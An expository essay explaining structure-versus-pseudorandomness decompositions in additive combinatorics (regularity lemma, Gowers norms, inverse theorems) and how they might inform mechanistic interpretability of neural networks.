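# Structure versus randomness as a way to explain what neural networks compute

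## Background: structured objects, random-looking objects and neural networks

Structure versus randomness is a theme of additive combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that looks for patterns in sets of whole numbers. When an object is too complicated to describe in full, mathematicians write it as a structured part, which a few simple pieces describe, plus a pseudorandom part, which no test in a chosen class can distinguish from noise. Neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI systems, are also hard to describe in full. Some of what happens inside them follows rules that people can state, and much of the rest looks like noise.

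### Why the mathematics needed two kinds of argument

The standard example is a theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975. An arithmetic progression is a list of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. A set of integers has positive upper density if it contains at least some fixed positive percentage of the integers from −N to N for infinitely many N. Szemerédi showed that every such set contains infinitely many arithmetic progressions of every finite length.

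Terence Tao's *The Dichotomy Between Structure and Randomness, Arithmetic Progressions, and the Primes* traces the difficulty of Szemerédi's theorem to the fact that it assumes nothing about the set except its density. Suppose a set includes each integer independently with probability 1/10. A given five-term progression lies entirely in the set with probability 1 in 100,000, and because there are infinitely many candidates, infinitely many do. Now take the integers n for which the fractional part of √2·n is at most 1/10. This set has the same density but involves no randomness. It contains progressions because 169·√2 is about 239.002, so adding 169 to n barely changes the fractional part. The numbers 0, 169, 338 and so on up to 7,943 all belong to the set and form a progression of 48 terms.

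Neither argument works for the other set. The probabilistic one needs the memberships of different integers to be independent, but in the √2 set, if n belongs, n + 169 very probably belongs too. The algebraic one needs an approximate period such as 169, and a random set has none. Other sets fall between these two kinds. Tao replaces n by n² in the √2 example and gets a set in which the membership of n gives no information, in the long run, about the membership of n + L, so testing pairs reveals no pattern. Yet the memberships of n and n + L together do constrain that of n + 2L. Keeping a random half of any of these orderly sets also gives an intermediate set. Tao's survey covers four proofs of Szemerédi's theorem, from combinatorics, Fourier analysis, hypergraph theory and ergodic theory (the study of long-run averages in dynamical systems). All four rest on some version of the same intermediate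 result, that any set of positive density, or a sizeable part of it, looks like a structured set with members removed at random.

Two sets with the same density can contain a pattern different numbers of times. Tao (2007) compares the odd numbers with a set chosen by coin flips in the lecture post *Simons Lecture I*. Both sets have density 1/2, but among the numbers up to N, the odd numbers contain about N/2 pairs of the form n, n + 2, and the coin-flip set contains only about N/4. The primes have both structured and random-looking features. All but one of them are odd, which is structure, while their last digits are spread evenly over 1, 3, 7 and 9, as random choices would be.

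Graphs show the same contrast. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of the pairs. If 1,000 vertices are divided into two halves and each vertex is joined to all 500 in the other half, the result is a complete bipartite graph with 250,000 edges, about half of the 499,500 possible. A random graph in which a coin flip decides whether to join each pair has almost the same number of edges. But the bipartite graph contains no triangles, because at least two of any three vertices lie in the same half and so are not joined, while the random graph contains about 20.8 million, one eighth of all possible triples.

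If each edge of the bipartite graph is deleted with probability one half, the resulting graph still has no triangles, so it does not behave like a random graph, but a full description of it would have to list 250,000 coin flips. The graph can be written as a table with a 1 for every joined pair of vertices and a 0 for every other pair. The structured part of the table is 1/2 for each pair that crosses between the halves and 0 for each pair within a half. The remainder is +1/2 or −1/2, at random, for each crossing pair. These entries are as large as those of the structured part, but they nearly cancel when added up over all pairs between two large groups of vertices. The structured part alone is therefore enough to estimate the number of edges between large groups, or the number of triangles. Szemerédi's regularity lemma extends this kind of approximate description to every large graph, with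 a bounded number of groups in place of the two halves.

### What a neural network is made of

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each coordinate, giving σ(Wx + b) (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of W and b are the network's weights. Training sets them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a score for the network's errors on its training data. The vector that a layer produces for a particular input is called an activation, and a single coordinate of it is a neuron. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations still depend on the input.

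Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, for each position, returns a probability for every possible next token. It alternates layers of the kind just described with attention layers, which move information between positions. Each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its result to it.

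Researchers usually model a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates at the last word may predict whether the subject is plural. Adding a suitable vector to that activation may make "are" more likely than "is" as the next word.

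An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but networks seem to represent far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis, due to Elhage and colleagues, is that they use directions that are only close to perpendicular. For a fixed tolerance, the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. However, features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active at full strength, a reading of one of them gives about 1.31 instead of 1. The error is larger for two features that are not neighbours, because their directions are 144 degrees apart and the reading drops to about 0.19. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at the same time.

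In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out which computations a trained network has learned. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three steps, which are to decompose the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The first step is already difficult because the units that engineers built into the network don't match the units of the computation. Single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and so do attention heads, the components of an attention layer. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations may span more than one. When researchers find a mechanism, it can be very different from what a person would have written. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number using a Fourier transform,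 which people understood only after taking the network apart.

A popular tool for the decomposition is the sparse autoencoder, a separate model that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the size of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero.

### What to split, and what to call noise

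The question is whether one can split a network's computation into mechanisms that people can describe and a remainder they can safely treat as noise. The answer depends largely on what "noise" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce is often small, perhaps 5 per cent of the squared length, but it can still have a large effect on what the model does. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues showing that, in several chat models, a single direction in the residual stream controls whether the model refuses a request. One direction among thousands may account for very little of an activation's length, so a reconstruction could lose it and still score well.

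In combinatorics, an object counts as random-looking if it is pseudorandom, meaning nearly uncorrelated with every test in a stated class. The coin-flip entries of the thinned graph were pseudorandom but not small, and Tao's stronger structure theorems accordingly have separate terms for small and pseudorandom errors. Whether something counts as pseudorandom also depends on who is testing it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the example of cryptographic generators, short programs that stretch a secret key into a long string of bits. Anyone with the key can reproduce every bit, but without it no efficient algorithm can tell the string from coin flips, assuming the standard conjectures of cryptography hold.

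When the goal is to understand a network, noise should probably mean whatever can be removed without changing the network's behaviour. Observation alone cannot identify noise in this sense. Levine points out that a direction that predicts a feature may only be correlated with it, so testing whether the network uses the direction requires replacing that component of the activation with its value on a different input and checking whether the behaviour changes. An obvious pattern in the activations can have no effect on the output, and a network can also depend on something that looks random under every test anyone has tried.

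The object to split can also vary. One candidate outside the network is the function it should learn to predict, which for a language model is the probability of each next token given the text so far. This candidate has the oldest link to the mathematics. In *Structure and Pseudorandomness* (2007), Corfield noticed that Tao's illustrations closely resembled those in a tutorial on learning as data compression. The abstract of *Structure vs. randomness*, a 2015 talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, traced the regularity lemma and boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one, to a single principle. According to a report by gentic.news, Tao has described natural language as "partly structured and partly random", a middle ground for which mathematics has no mature theory.

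More recent work makes the connection precise for particular cases. Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and content it cannot predict, such as randomly generated passwords in a configuration file. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, summarises a theorem about efficient models of a certain kind. If such a model learns from the output of a cryptographic generator and does at least as well as the uniform distribution, it must be essentially the uniform distribution, which means it represents output it cannot compute as random.

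*Holographic Functions and Neural Networks* (Szegedy, 2026) makes the most direct use of the combinatorial tools. Szegedy studies functions that map a string of n bits to a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the input has some property. Such a function is "holographic" if, for every input, one can usually estimate its value closely from a fixed number of randomly sampled bits, however long the string. Szegedy proves that, up to changes in the constants, these are the functions that neural networks with a bounded number of neurons and bounded weights can approximate. They are also the functions close to a low-degree polynomial in a few weighted sums of the bits. One step of the proof uses a relative of the regularity lemma to sort the bit positions into a bounded number of groups, after which a sampled bit's exact position no longer matters, only its group. Parity, which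 depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, is not holographic because changing any single bit reverses it. The bounds are far from practical, since the lemma allows up to 2 to the power 153,600 groups for three sampled bits and a tolerance of 0.1. The theorem concerns only the function that a network computes and does not explain how a trained network arrives at it.

That requires splitting the activations or the weights. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a sum of a few simple pieces plus a remainder, the same form as decompositions in combinatorics. The resemblance is only in form, because training makes the remainder small but does not require it to be pseudorandom with respect to any class of tests, let alone useless to later layers.

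The weights are fixed, so a split of them into structured and random parts would hold for all inputs. The hope is that some of the connections implement mechanisms while others are left over from the random starting values or are side effects of packing many features into few dimensions. It is less clear what would count as structure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates structure with compressibility, the possibility of a description shorter than the data. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, treats it as the reason an estimate that assumes independence goes wrong, and concedes that ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure. Nobody has such a list for the weights of a language model, though combinatorialists do for some of their own problems. When they count progressions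 of length three, for example, they know that the structured objects to look for are waves of a single frequency.

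## How an object is split into a structured part and a pseudorandom part

For progressions of length three, the simple objects are waves. Other problems need other simple objects, but the method of splitting is the same. Tao (2007), in *Structure and randomness in combinatorics*, describes this method for any collection of simple objects, using little more than Pythagoras' theorem.

### Definitions

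The objects to split are vectors in a space H with an inner product ⟨f, g⟩. The length of f is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, and its squared length ‖f‖² is called its energy. The dimension of H may be enormous. A function that assigns a number to every string of 100 bits, for example, is a vector with 2¹⁰⁰ coordinates, so a useful bound must not depend on the dimension. Whoever applies the method then chooses a finite set S of basic structured vectors, each of length at most 1. Two definitions follow from the choice of S:

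- f is (M, K)-structured if it is a sum c₁v₁ + … + c_M v_M, where every vᵢ belongs to S and every coefficient lies between −K and K.
- f is ε-pseudorandom if |⟨f, v⟩| ≤ ε for every v in S.

Many vectors are neither structured nor pseudorandom, and a few are both. For example, if v is in S, then 0.01v is structured because it consists of a single structured piece, and pseudorandom because it is too short to correlate with any vector in S by more than 0.01.

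The standard example is the space of functions on strings of n bits, where ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x)g(x) over all 2ⁿ strings. S consists of 2ⁿ waves, one for each set of bit positions. A wave equals +1 if the string has an even number of ones in those positions and −1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient of f at the wave v is ⟨f, v⟩. The waves have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the energy of f is the sum of the squares of its Fourier coefficients.

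### Removing one correlation at a time

Suppose that ‖f‖ ≤ 1 and that f is not ε-pseudorandom. Then S contains some v with |⟨f, v⟩| > ε. Let c = ⟨f, v⟩/‖v‖², so that cv is the projection of f onto v. The difference f − cv is perpendicular to v, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖f − cv‖² = ‖f‖² − ⟨f, v⟩²/‖v‖² ≤ ‖f‖² − ε²,

where the last step uses ‖v‖ ≤ 1. The coefficient c cannot be very large either. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |⟨f, v⟩| is at most ‖v‖, so ‖v‖ is greater than ε and |c| is at most 1/‖v‖, which is less than 1/ε. This is the energy-decrement lemma: a vector that fails the test for pseudorandomness has a structured piece whose removal lowers its energy by at least ε².

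Tao turns the lemma into a procedure.

1. Start with g = 0 and h = f.
2. If h is ε-pseudorandom, stop.
3. Otherwise find a v in S that correlates with h by more than ε, move the projection cv from h to g, and go back to step 2.

The energy of h starts at no more than 1 and is never negative. Each pass removes at least ε² of it, so there are at most 1/ε² passes. This proves the weak structure theorem: every f of length at most 1 is a sum g + h in which g is (1/ε², 1/ε)-structured and h is ε-pseudorandom. For ε = 0.1, the structured part needs at most 100 pieces, whatever the dimension of H. In signal processing, the variant that always picks the largest correlation is called matching pursuit.

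With perpendicular waves, the procedure collects the large Fourier coefficients. When elements of S are not perpendicular, removing one can bring back a correlation with another. For example, suppose S contains two unit vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.866), and let f = (0.8, 0.6) and ε = 0.1. If the procedure starts with v₂, it removes 0.92v₂, then 0.34v₁, and then puts back 0.17v₂, because the second step created a new correlation with v₂. It ends with g ≈ 0.34v₁ + 0.75v₂. If it starts with v₁, it takes four steps and ends with g ≈ 0.54v₁ + 0.65v₂. Both results satisfy the theorem, so the split is not unique, and each element's coefficient depends on the order of the steps.

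Tao's second version of the procedure avoids the back and forth by projecting f, after each new v, onto the space spanned by all the elements chosen so far. The remainder is then perpendicular to all of them. In the example, this recovers f exactly after two steps. However, the bound on the coefficients is weaker, because a combination of nearly parallel vectors may need large coefficients of opposite sign.

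### A numerical example

Suppose a function f on ten-bit strings has energy 1, with one Fourier coefficient of 0.6, one of 0.5 and a hundred of about 0.062. The squares are 0.36, 0.25 and a hundred times 0.0039, which add up to 1.

With ε = 0.1, the procedure first removes the wave with coefficient 0.6, which reduces the energy of the remainder from 1 to 0.64. It then removes the wave with coefficient 0.5, leaving 0.39. No other coefficient exceeds 0.1, so it stops after two steps, well below the theorem's limit of a hundred. The remainder is 0.1-pseudorandom because its energy is spread over a hundred waves, with a little on each. Like the coin flips in the thinned graph, it is not small. Its length is √0.39, or about 0.62, compared with 0.78 for the structured part.

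The result also depends on the tolerance. With ε = 0.05 the procedure removes all 102 waves and leaves no noise, whereas 39 per cent of the same function is noise at the other tolerance.

### Why a third part is needed

The weak theorem is easy to prove, but Tao finds it of little use in applications because the remainder is not pseudorandom enough compared with the complexity of the structured part. A sum of M waves takes the same value on all strings that agree on M parities, so it can divide the strings into up to 2^M cells. To count something inside one cell, the remainder must average close to zero in that cell, not just over the whole space. If the remainder is ε-pseudorandom, the available bound on its average over a cell is 2^M·ε, which for M = 100 and ε = 0.1 is a useless 10²⁹ or so. A smaller ε doesn't help, because the permitted M grows like 1/ε². The remainder's correlations have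 to be small compared with 1/2^M, where M is the number of pieces actually used.

A split into only two parts cannot always achieve this with a bounded number of pieces. For example, suppose a function's k-th largest Fourier coefficient is 2^(−k/2), so that the energies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose also that the remainder may correlate with each wave by at most 1/(10·2^M), where M is the number of waves in the structured part. The next coefficient is always above this limit, and moving its wave into the structured part lowers the limit again. The process ends only when no waves are left, so M is as large as the dimension. But the waves after the seventh have a combined energy of less than 0.008 and a combined length of less than 0.09, so seven waves are enough if a small error is acceptable.

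The strong structure theorem allows for such an error. Fix ε > 0 and any function F, however fast it grows. Then every f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 is a sum g + h + e, where, for some M below a bound that depends only on F and ε,

- g is (M, M)-structured,
- h is 1/F(M)-pseudorandom,
- e has length at most ε.

Only e has to be short. The correlations of h with S are as weak as one likes compared with the complexity of g.

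*Decompositions, approximate structure, transference, and the Hahn-Banach theorem* (Gowers 2008) gives a short proof for waves. List the waves in decreasing order of the size of their coefficients in f. The squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so the k-th coefficient is at most 1/√k. Choose cut points m₁ < m₂ < m₃ < ... so that m_{r+1} is at least F(m_r)² for every r. For any r, let g contain the first m_r waves, let e contain those from there to m_{r+1}, and let h contain the rest. Every coefficient in h is then at most 1/F(m_r), as required, so it remains only to find an r for which e is short enough. The middle blocks for different values of r have no waves in common, so their energies (squared lengths) add up to at most 1. At most 1/ε² of them can have energy above ε², so one of the first 1/ε² + 1 blocks must be short enough. The exponent 2 in F(m_r)² is right for correlations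 with single waves; Gowers uses a slightly different measure of pseudorandomness and a different exponent.

For a general S there is no such list. Tao instead applies the second, perpendicular version of the weak theorem repeatedly, each time to the previous remainder and with a much stricter tolerance. The energy of the remainder only decreases and never falls below zero, so at least one of the first 1/ε² + 1 rounds lowers it by ε² or less. The part extracted in that round has length at most ε and becomes e. The sum of the parts extracted in earlier rounds becomes g, and the remainder after that round becomes h.

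Another defect, which Tao describes in his survey of Szemerédi's theorem, is that the structured part of a function can take values outside the range 0 to 1 even when the function itself does not. For example, the function that equals 1 on the string 00 and 0 on the other three two-bit strings is the sum of four waves, each with coefficient 1/4. Without the wave that depends on both bits, the sum equals −1/4 on the string 11, which cannot be a probability. Gowers explains that this matters for counting progressions because even a sum of a few waves need not contain many of them unless it is non-negative. One remedy is to define the structured part as the average of f over each cell of a partition, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1.

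### Graphs: Szemerédi's regularity lemma

The table of a graph with n vertices is a vector with n² coordinates. Let the inner product of two tables be the average of the products of their matching entries. Let S be the set of rectangles, which are tables with a 1 wherever the row is in a set A and the column is in a set B, and a 0 elsewhere. The correlation of the remainder with a rectangle is then the true number of edges between A and B minus the number the structured part predicts, divided by n². The remainder is pseudorandom if this prediction is accurate for every pair of sets.

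The structured part of the previous section's thinned bipartite graph consists of two rectangles, each with coefficient 1/2. The remainder, the coin flips, has exactly the same length as the structured part, about 0.35. A lemma in *A tight lower bound for Szemerédi's regularity lemma* (Fox and Lovász, 2014) implies that, for some outcome of the flips, the remainder's correlation with every rectangle is at most 4/√n. This bound is 0.13 for a thousand vertices and 0.004 for a million, while the remainder's length stays at 0.35.

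A pair of vertex groups (A, B) in a graph is ε-regular if the density of edges between them is nearly uniform. More exactly, for every subset A′ containing at least a fraction ε of A and every subset B′ containing at least a fraction ε of B, the density between A′ and B′ must be within ε of the density between A and B. Szemerédi proved in his regularity lemma that the vertices of every graph can be partitioned into groups so that all but a fraction ε of the pairs of groups are ε-regular, and the number of groups is at most a bound that depends only on ε.

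Tao derives this from the strong structure theorem. The structured part g is built from at most M rectangles, which involve at most 2M sets of vertices. These sets divide the vertices into at most 2^(2M) cells. Dividing the cells further into groups of equal size leaves a few vertices over, and g is constant on each pair of groups. The error e is small on average, so it is small on most pairs. The pseudorandom part h sums to at most n²/F(M) over any rectangle, and choosing an F that grows fast enough makes this negligible even within a single pair of groups. On most pairs, then, the table is a constant plus deviations that cancel over all large subsets, which is the definition of regularity.

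The small error corresponds to the irregular pairs, as Green and Tao (2010) point out in *An arithmetic regularity lemma, an associated counting lemma, and applications*. In some graphs, irregular pairs are unavoidable. Conlon and Fox (2011), in *Bounds for graph regularity and removal lemmas*, illustrate this with the half-graph, which has vertices a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ and joins aᵢ to bⱼ when i ≤ j, so its table is shaped like a staircase. If one cuts both rows of vertices into k consecutive groups, most pairs of groups are completely full or completely empty, but the k pairs along the diagonal are half-filled triangles and irregular. Any other partition into k groups also leaves a number of irregular pairs proportional to k. The half-graph's rule is short and involves no randomness, but it is not a short sum of rectangles, so part of it ends up in the error.

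### How large the bounds are

The bound on M in the strong theorem comes from iterating F about 1/ε² times. When the theorem is used, F usually grows exponentially, so the bound is a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) with a height of order 1/ε². Towers of height 1, 2, 3 and 4 equal 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The tower of height 5 has 19,729 digits.

The same growth appears in the direct proof of the regularity lemma, which Fox and Lovász give in full. They measure the energy of the structured part by the partition's mean square density, which is the average of the squared edge densities over all pairs of groups, weighted by size. While the partition is too irregular, they find for each pair of groups the subsets whose density deviates most and cut the groups along them. Each round raises the mean square density by at least 4ε², and the total rise is at most 1/4, so there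 are at most 1/(16ε²) rounds, or six for ε = 0.1. But a round can turn k groups into k·2^(k+1), so the upper bound on the number of groups goes from 1 to 4, then 128, then 2¹³⁶ (about 9 × 10⁴⁰), and the next bound has more than 10⁴⁰ digits.

No better proof can remove the tower-type bound. Gowers constructed graphs that need a tower-type number of groups, and Moshkovitz and Shapira later gave a simpler argument in *A Short Proof of Gowers' Lower Bound for the Regularity Lemma* (2013). Fox and Lovász then proved that the tower's height must be of order 1/ε² in the version above, which matches the upper bound. Their graph has some irregularity at each of about 1/ε² scales, and each scale has exponentially more groups than the one before, so a partition that misses the finest scales stays irregular. The constant in front of 1/ε² in their proof is 10⁻²⁶, which they did not try to optimise, so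 the lower bound is trivial until ε is as small as about 10⁻¹³. The result does not establish how many groups a graph needs at ε = 0.1, or how many a typical graph needs.

Far fewer pieces are enough when the requirements are weaker. Applying the weak structure theorem to graphs gives, up to details, a lemma of Frieze and Kannan, which controls edge counts only relative to all n² pairs of vertices. For ε = 0.1, it needs at most 100 rectangles. A partition with this property needs at most exponentially many groups in 1/ε², and Conlon and Fox proved that some graphs require that many. Restricting the class of graphs also reduces the number of groups. For graphs defined by a bounded number of polynomial inequalities between points in space, the full regularity lemma needs only polynomially many groups in 1/ε, an earlier result that *Regularity for hypergraphs with bounded VC₂ dimension* (2025)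 cites.

Carenini and Franchi (2026), in *A unified abstract regularity lemma*, show that the towers come from the growth in each round, not from the number of rounds. Their single theorem yields the regularity lemma for graphs, its analogue for sets in a vector space over a finite field, and a version for functions of n bits. All three take at most 1/ε² rounds, rounded up, and differ only in the growth per round. In the version for bits, one chooses a set T of positions such that, for most settings of the bits in T, fixing up to r more positions hardly changes the function's average. A round can enlarge T from t positions to t + r·2^t. Even for r = 1, the maximum size of T grows from 0 to 1, 3, 11 and 2,059 in four rounds.

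### What the theorem takes as given

The set S must be chosen before the procedure starts. The proofs assume only that its elements have length at most 1, and the bound of 1/ε² steps does not depend on how many elements it has. If f has length 1 and is itself added to S, then f is structured with a single piece. Less extreme additions can also turn pseudorandom functions into structured ones. For example, a function that is pseudorandom with respect to waves may be a single structured object once S includes quadratic phases, which are waves whose sign depends on products of bits. In his closing remarks, Tao notes that all his procedures use a fixed set of structures, and suggests that letting the set change between steps may be better for some applications.

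Even the number of pieces depends on S, and a structured part with few pieces may not have a short description, let alone one that a person could understand. For example, a graph with 1,000 vertices has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible rectangles, counting each pair of vertex sets separately, so naming one takes 2,000 bits. A structured part made of 100 rectangles therefore takes 200,000 bits to write down, not counting the coefficients, compared with 499,500 bits for the whole graph.

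The split exists for every f of length at most 1, even pure noise, so its existence is no evidence that f has structure. Suppose a coin flip sets the value of f to +1 or −1 on each string of 20 bits. The energy of f is 1, but its Fourier coefficients are typically around 0.001 and almost certainly all below 0.1. The procedure then stops before its first step, with g = 0 and h = f. The evidence for structure is how much of the energy g captures and with how many pieces. In the numerical example, g captures 61 per cent of the energy with two waves, while here it captures none.

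## Pseudorandom for which tests, and when the pseudorandom part can be ignored

Splitting f into a structured part g and a pseudorandom part h saves work only if one can then ignore h, which depends on the quantity being calculated. The thinned bipartite graph is a simple example. Its table contains only 0s and 1s, so the sum of the entries equals the sum of their squares. The non-zero entries of the structured part are all 1/2. They add up to almost exactly the right total, but their squares, each 1/4, add up to only about half of it. In mathematics, a counting lemma is a result showing that a pseudorandom part barely changes a particular quantity. The standard examples concern arithmetic progressions.

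### Three-term progressions and waves

Peluse's *Finding arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers* (2025) works with the integers modulo an odd number M large enough that progressions cannot wrap around. The waves now have complex values. The wave of frequency ξ equals e(ξx/M) at x, where e(t) is the point t full turns around the unit circle from 1. The Fourier coefficient f̂(ξ) is the average of f(x)·e(−ξx/M) over all x, and f is the sum of all the waves, each multiplied by its coefficient.

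For three functions, let Λ(f₁, f₂, f₃) be the average of f₁(x)·f₂(x + r)·f₃(x + 2r) over all x and r. If all three are the function 1_A, which equals 1 on a set A and 0 elsewhere, this is the proportion of pairs (x, r) for which x, x + r and x + 2r all belong to A. Now suppose the three functions are single waves with frequencies ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃. Their product is

e( [(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃)x + (ξ₂ + 2ξ₃)r] / M ).

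This averages to zero unless both brackets are zero, which requires ξ₁ = ξ₃ and ξ₂ = −2ξ₃. All other combinations of waves drop out, so

Λ(f₁, f₂, f₃) = the sum over ξ of f̂₁(ξ)·f̂₂(−2ξ)·f̂₃(ξ).

If A has density α, the term for ξ = 0 is α³, the same proportion as for a random set. Let ε be the size of the largest coefficient at any other frequency. Each remaining term has one factor of size at most ε, and the products of the other two factors add up to at most α, the energy of 1_A. The proportion therefore differs from α³ by at most αε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, it lies between 0.0009 and 0.0011.

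The same argument applies to a split 1_A = g + h in which h has correlation at most ε with every wave. Replacing 1_A with g in one of the three positions changes Λ by a term that contains h once and is at most αε. Replacing it in all three positions changes Λ by at most 3αε, even if h has most of the energy. This bound is useful only if the count for g is well above 3αε. A g with many waves may have a very small count, which is one reason to use the strong structure theorem.

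Roth used the inequality in the opposite direction in 1953. If the only three-term progressions in A are the trivial ones with r = 0, the proportion is α/M, which is almost zero when M is large. The proportion can differ from α³ by at most αε, so ε must be at least about α². A set of density 0.1 with only trivial progressions must therefore correlate with some wave by about 0.01 or more.

### A quadratic pattern that waves miss

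Small Fourier coefficients do not guarantee that a set has the number of four-term progressions expected in a random set of the same density. Let B be the quadratic version of the √2 set, consisting of the integers n for which the fractional part of √2·n² is at most 1/10. All its Fourier coefficients except the one at frequency zero tend to zero as the range of integers grows, so B passes every linear test. It also has the expected number of three-term progressions. Two terms of such a progression do constrain the third, but the constraint changes with the common difference r, and its effect averages out over all r.

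The fourth term is different because of the identity

x² − 3(x + r)² + 3(x + 2r)² − (x + 3r)² = 0.

If the first three terms of a progression have fractional parts u, v and w, the fourth has u − 3v + 3w, up to a whole number. When u, v and w all lie between 0 and 0.1, this value is between −0.3 and 0.4, and it falls between 0 and 0.1 with probability 8/27, or about 0.30. For a random set of the same density, the probability would be 0.1, so B contains about three times as many four-term progressions as such a set. Peluse's version of the set has density 1/1000, and its ratio is about 300.

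Tao gives a similar example for strings of bits, a quadratic phase that equals +1 if the number of pairs of ones in the string is even and −1 if it is odd. For strings of 20 bits, each of its Fourier coefficients is +1/1,024 or −1/1,024, about the typical size for a function whose values come from coin flips. Linear tests therefore detect no structure in either function, even though a simple rule defines the quadratic phase.

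### The Gowers norms

In his proof of Szemerédi's theorem, Gowers introduced measures of pseudorandomness that do not depend on a list of waves. They compare a function with shifted copies of itself. For a real function f on the integers modulo M, the first two are:

- (U² norm of f)⁴ = the average of f(x)·f(x + r₁)·f(x + r₂)·f(x + r₁ + r₂) over all x, r₁ and r₂.
- (U³ norm of f)⁸ = the average, over all x, r₁, r₂ and r₃, of the product of f at the eight points x, x + r₁, x + r₂, x + r₃, x + r₁ + r₂, x + r₁ + r₃, x + r₂ + r₃ and x + r₁ + r₂ + r₃.

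The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and the eight points are the corners of a box. For complex functions, one takes the complex conjugate of f at every corner with an odd number of shifts. If |f| is at most 1, both norms lie between 0 and 1.

The fourth power of the U² norm equals the sum of the fourth powers of the sizes of the Fourier coefficients, so the U² norm is small exactly when no Fourier coefficient is large. The U³ norm is a stricter test. The quadratic phase e(x²/M) has M Fourier coefficients of size 1/√M each, so its U² norm is M to the power −1/4, which is 0.01 when M is 100 million. But multiplying its value at x by the conjugate of its value at x + r₁ cancels the squares of x and leaves only a linear wave. The other two shifts cancel that wave, so every product in the U³ average is exactly 1, and the U³ norm is also 1.

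The counting lemma for four-term progressions uses the U³ norm. For a set A of density α, the proportion of these progressions that lie in A differs from α⁴ by at most twice the U³ norm of 1_A − α. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality three times. Each application eliminates one of the four functions in the average and replaces the others by products of shifted copies, until only copies of 1_A − α remain, at the corners of a box. Eliminating a function requires only that its values have size at most 1, so a function with small U³ norm makes a negligible contribution whatever the other three bounded functions are. Progressions of length k need the U norm of order k − 1 in the same way. The norms never decrease as the order rises, so a function with a small norm of one order also has small norms of every lower order.

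### What an inverse theorem adds

A large U³ norm shows that a function is not pseudorandom in this sense, but identifying the pattern requires an inverse theorem, which states that every bounded function with a large norm correlates with some member of a known family of structured functions. For the U² norm, the family consists of the waves, and a bounded function with norm at least δ has a correlation of at least δ² with one of them. The family given by an inverse theorem can serve as the set S of basic structured vectors. When the procedure for removing correlations stops, the remainder must then have a small norm, so it is negligible by the counting lemma.

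Another inverse theorem takes almost no work to prove. For a real function f on bit strings, Tao defines the dual function of f at x by taking every box with a corner at x, multiplying the values of f at the other corners, and averaging these products. The correlation of f with its dual function is, by definition, a power of the norm. A function with a large norm therefore always correlates with its dual function, but the dual function is built from f and may be as hard to describe as f. Tao calls this characterisation "soft", but it is strong enough to prove Szemerédi's theorem and the Green–Tao theorem that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions.

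A more explicit family was hard to find. Gowers showed that a function with a large norm correlates with polynomial phases, a different one on each of many short progressions. The converse fails, because a function with an unrelated random wave on each short interval has the same kind of local correlation but a very small U² norm. Quadratic phases, the obvious family for the whole range, are too small a family for the U³ norm. Peluse's counterexample is a function of numbers written as x + Ly, where L is about √M. It equals e(xy/L) when x and y are both below L/100 and 0 otherwise. As M grows, its U³ norm stays above a positive constant, while its correlation with every quadratic phase tends to zero.

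Green, Tao and Ziegler proved in 2012 that, over the integers, nilsequences are sufficient for every order. A nilsequence consists of the values of a continuous function at successive positions of a point moving along a polynomial path on a nilmanifold. Nilmanifolds generalise the torus and are built from groups such as the upper triangular matrices. The theorem has to limit the dimension and complexity of the nilmanifold and the steepness of the function. Peluse shows that without these limits, every function on the numbers from 1 to N agrees with some nilsequence, so the theorem would be trivial.

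Tao conjectured in 2007 that ordinary polynomials modulo 2 were enough for bit strings. According to Milićević's *A quasipolynomial inverse theorem for the U^k(F_p^n) norm in the high characteristic* (2026), the general theorem for such small moduli needs a larger family, the non-classical polynomials, so the first natural list of structures was incomplete even in these highly symmetric settings.

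### How much correlation the theorems guarantee

How useful an inverse theorem is depends on how much correlation it guarantees when the norm is δ. Milićević distinguishes polynomial bounds, such as δ², from quasipolynomial ones, such as exp(−(log 1/δ)²), and exponential ones, such as exp(−1/δ). The theorems leave the constants unspecified, but for δ = 0.01 these three examples give correlations of 10⁻⁴, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Detecting a correlation c by sampling takes roughly 1/c² samples, so the quasipolynomial example would require about 3 × 10¹⁸.

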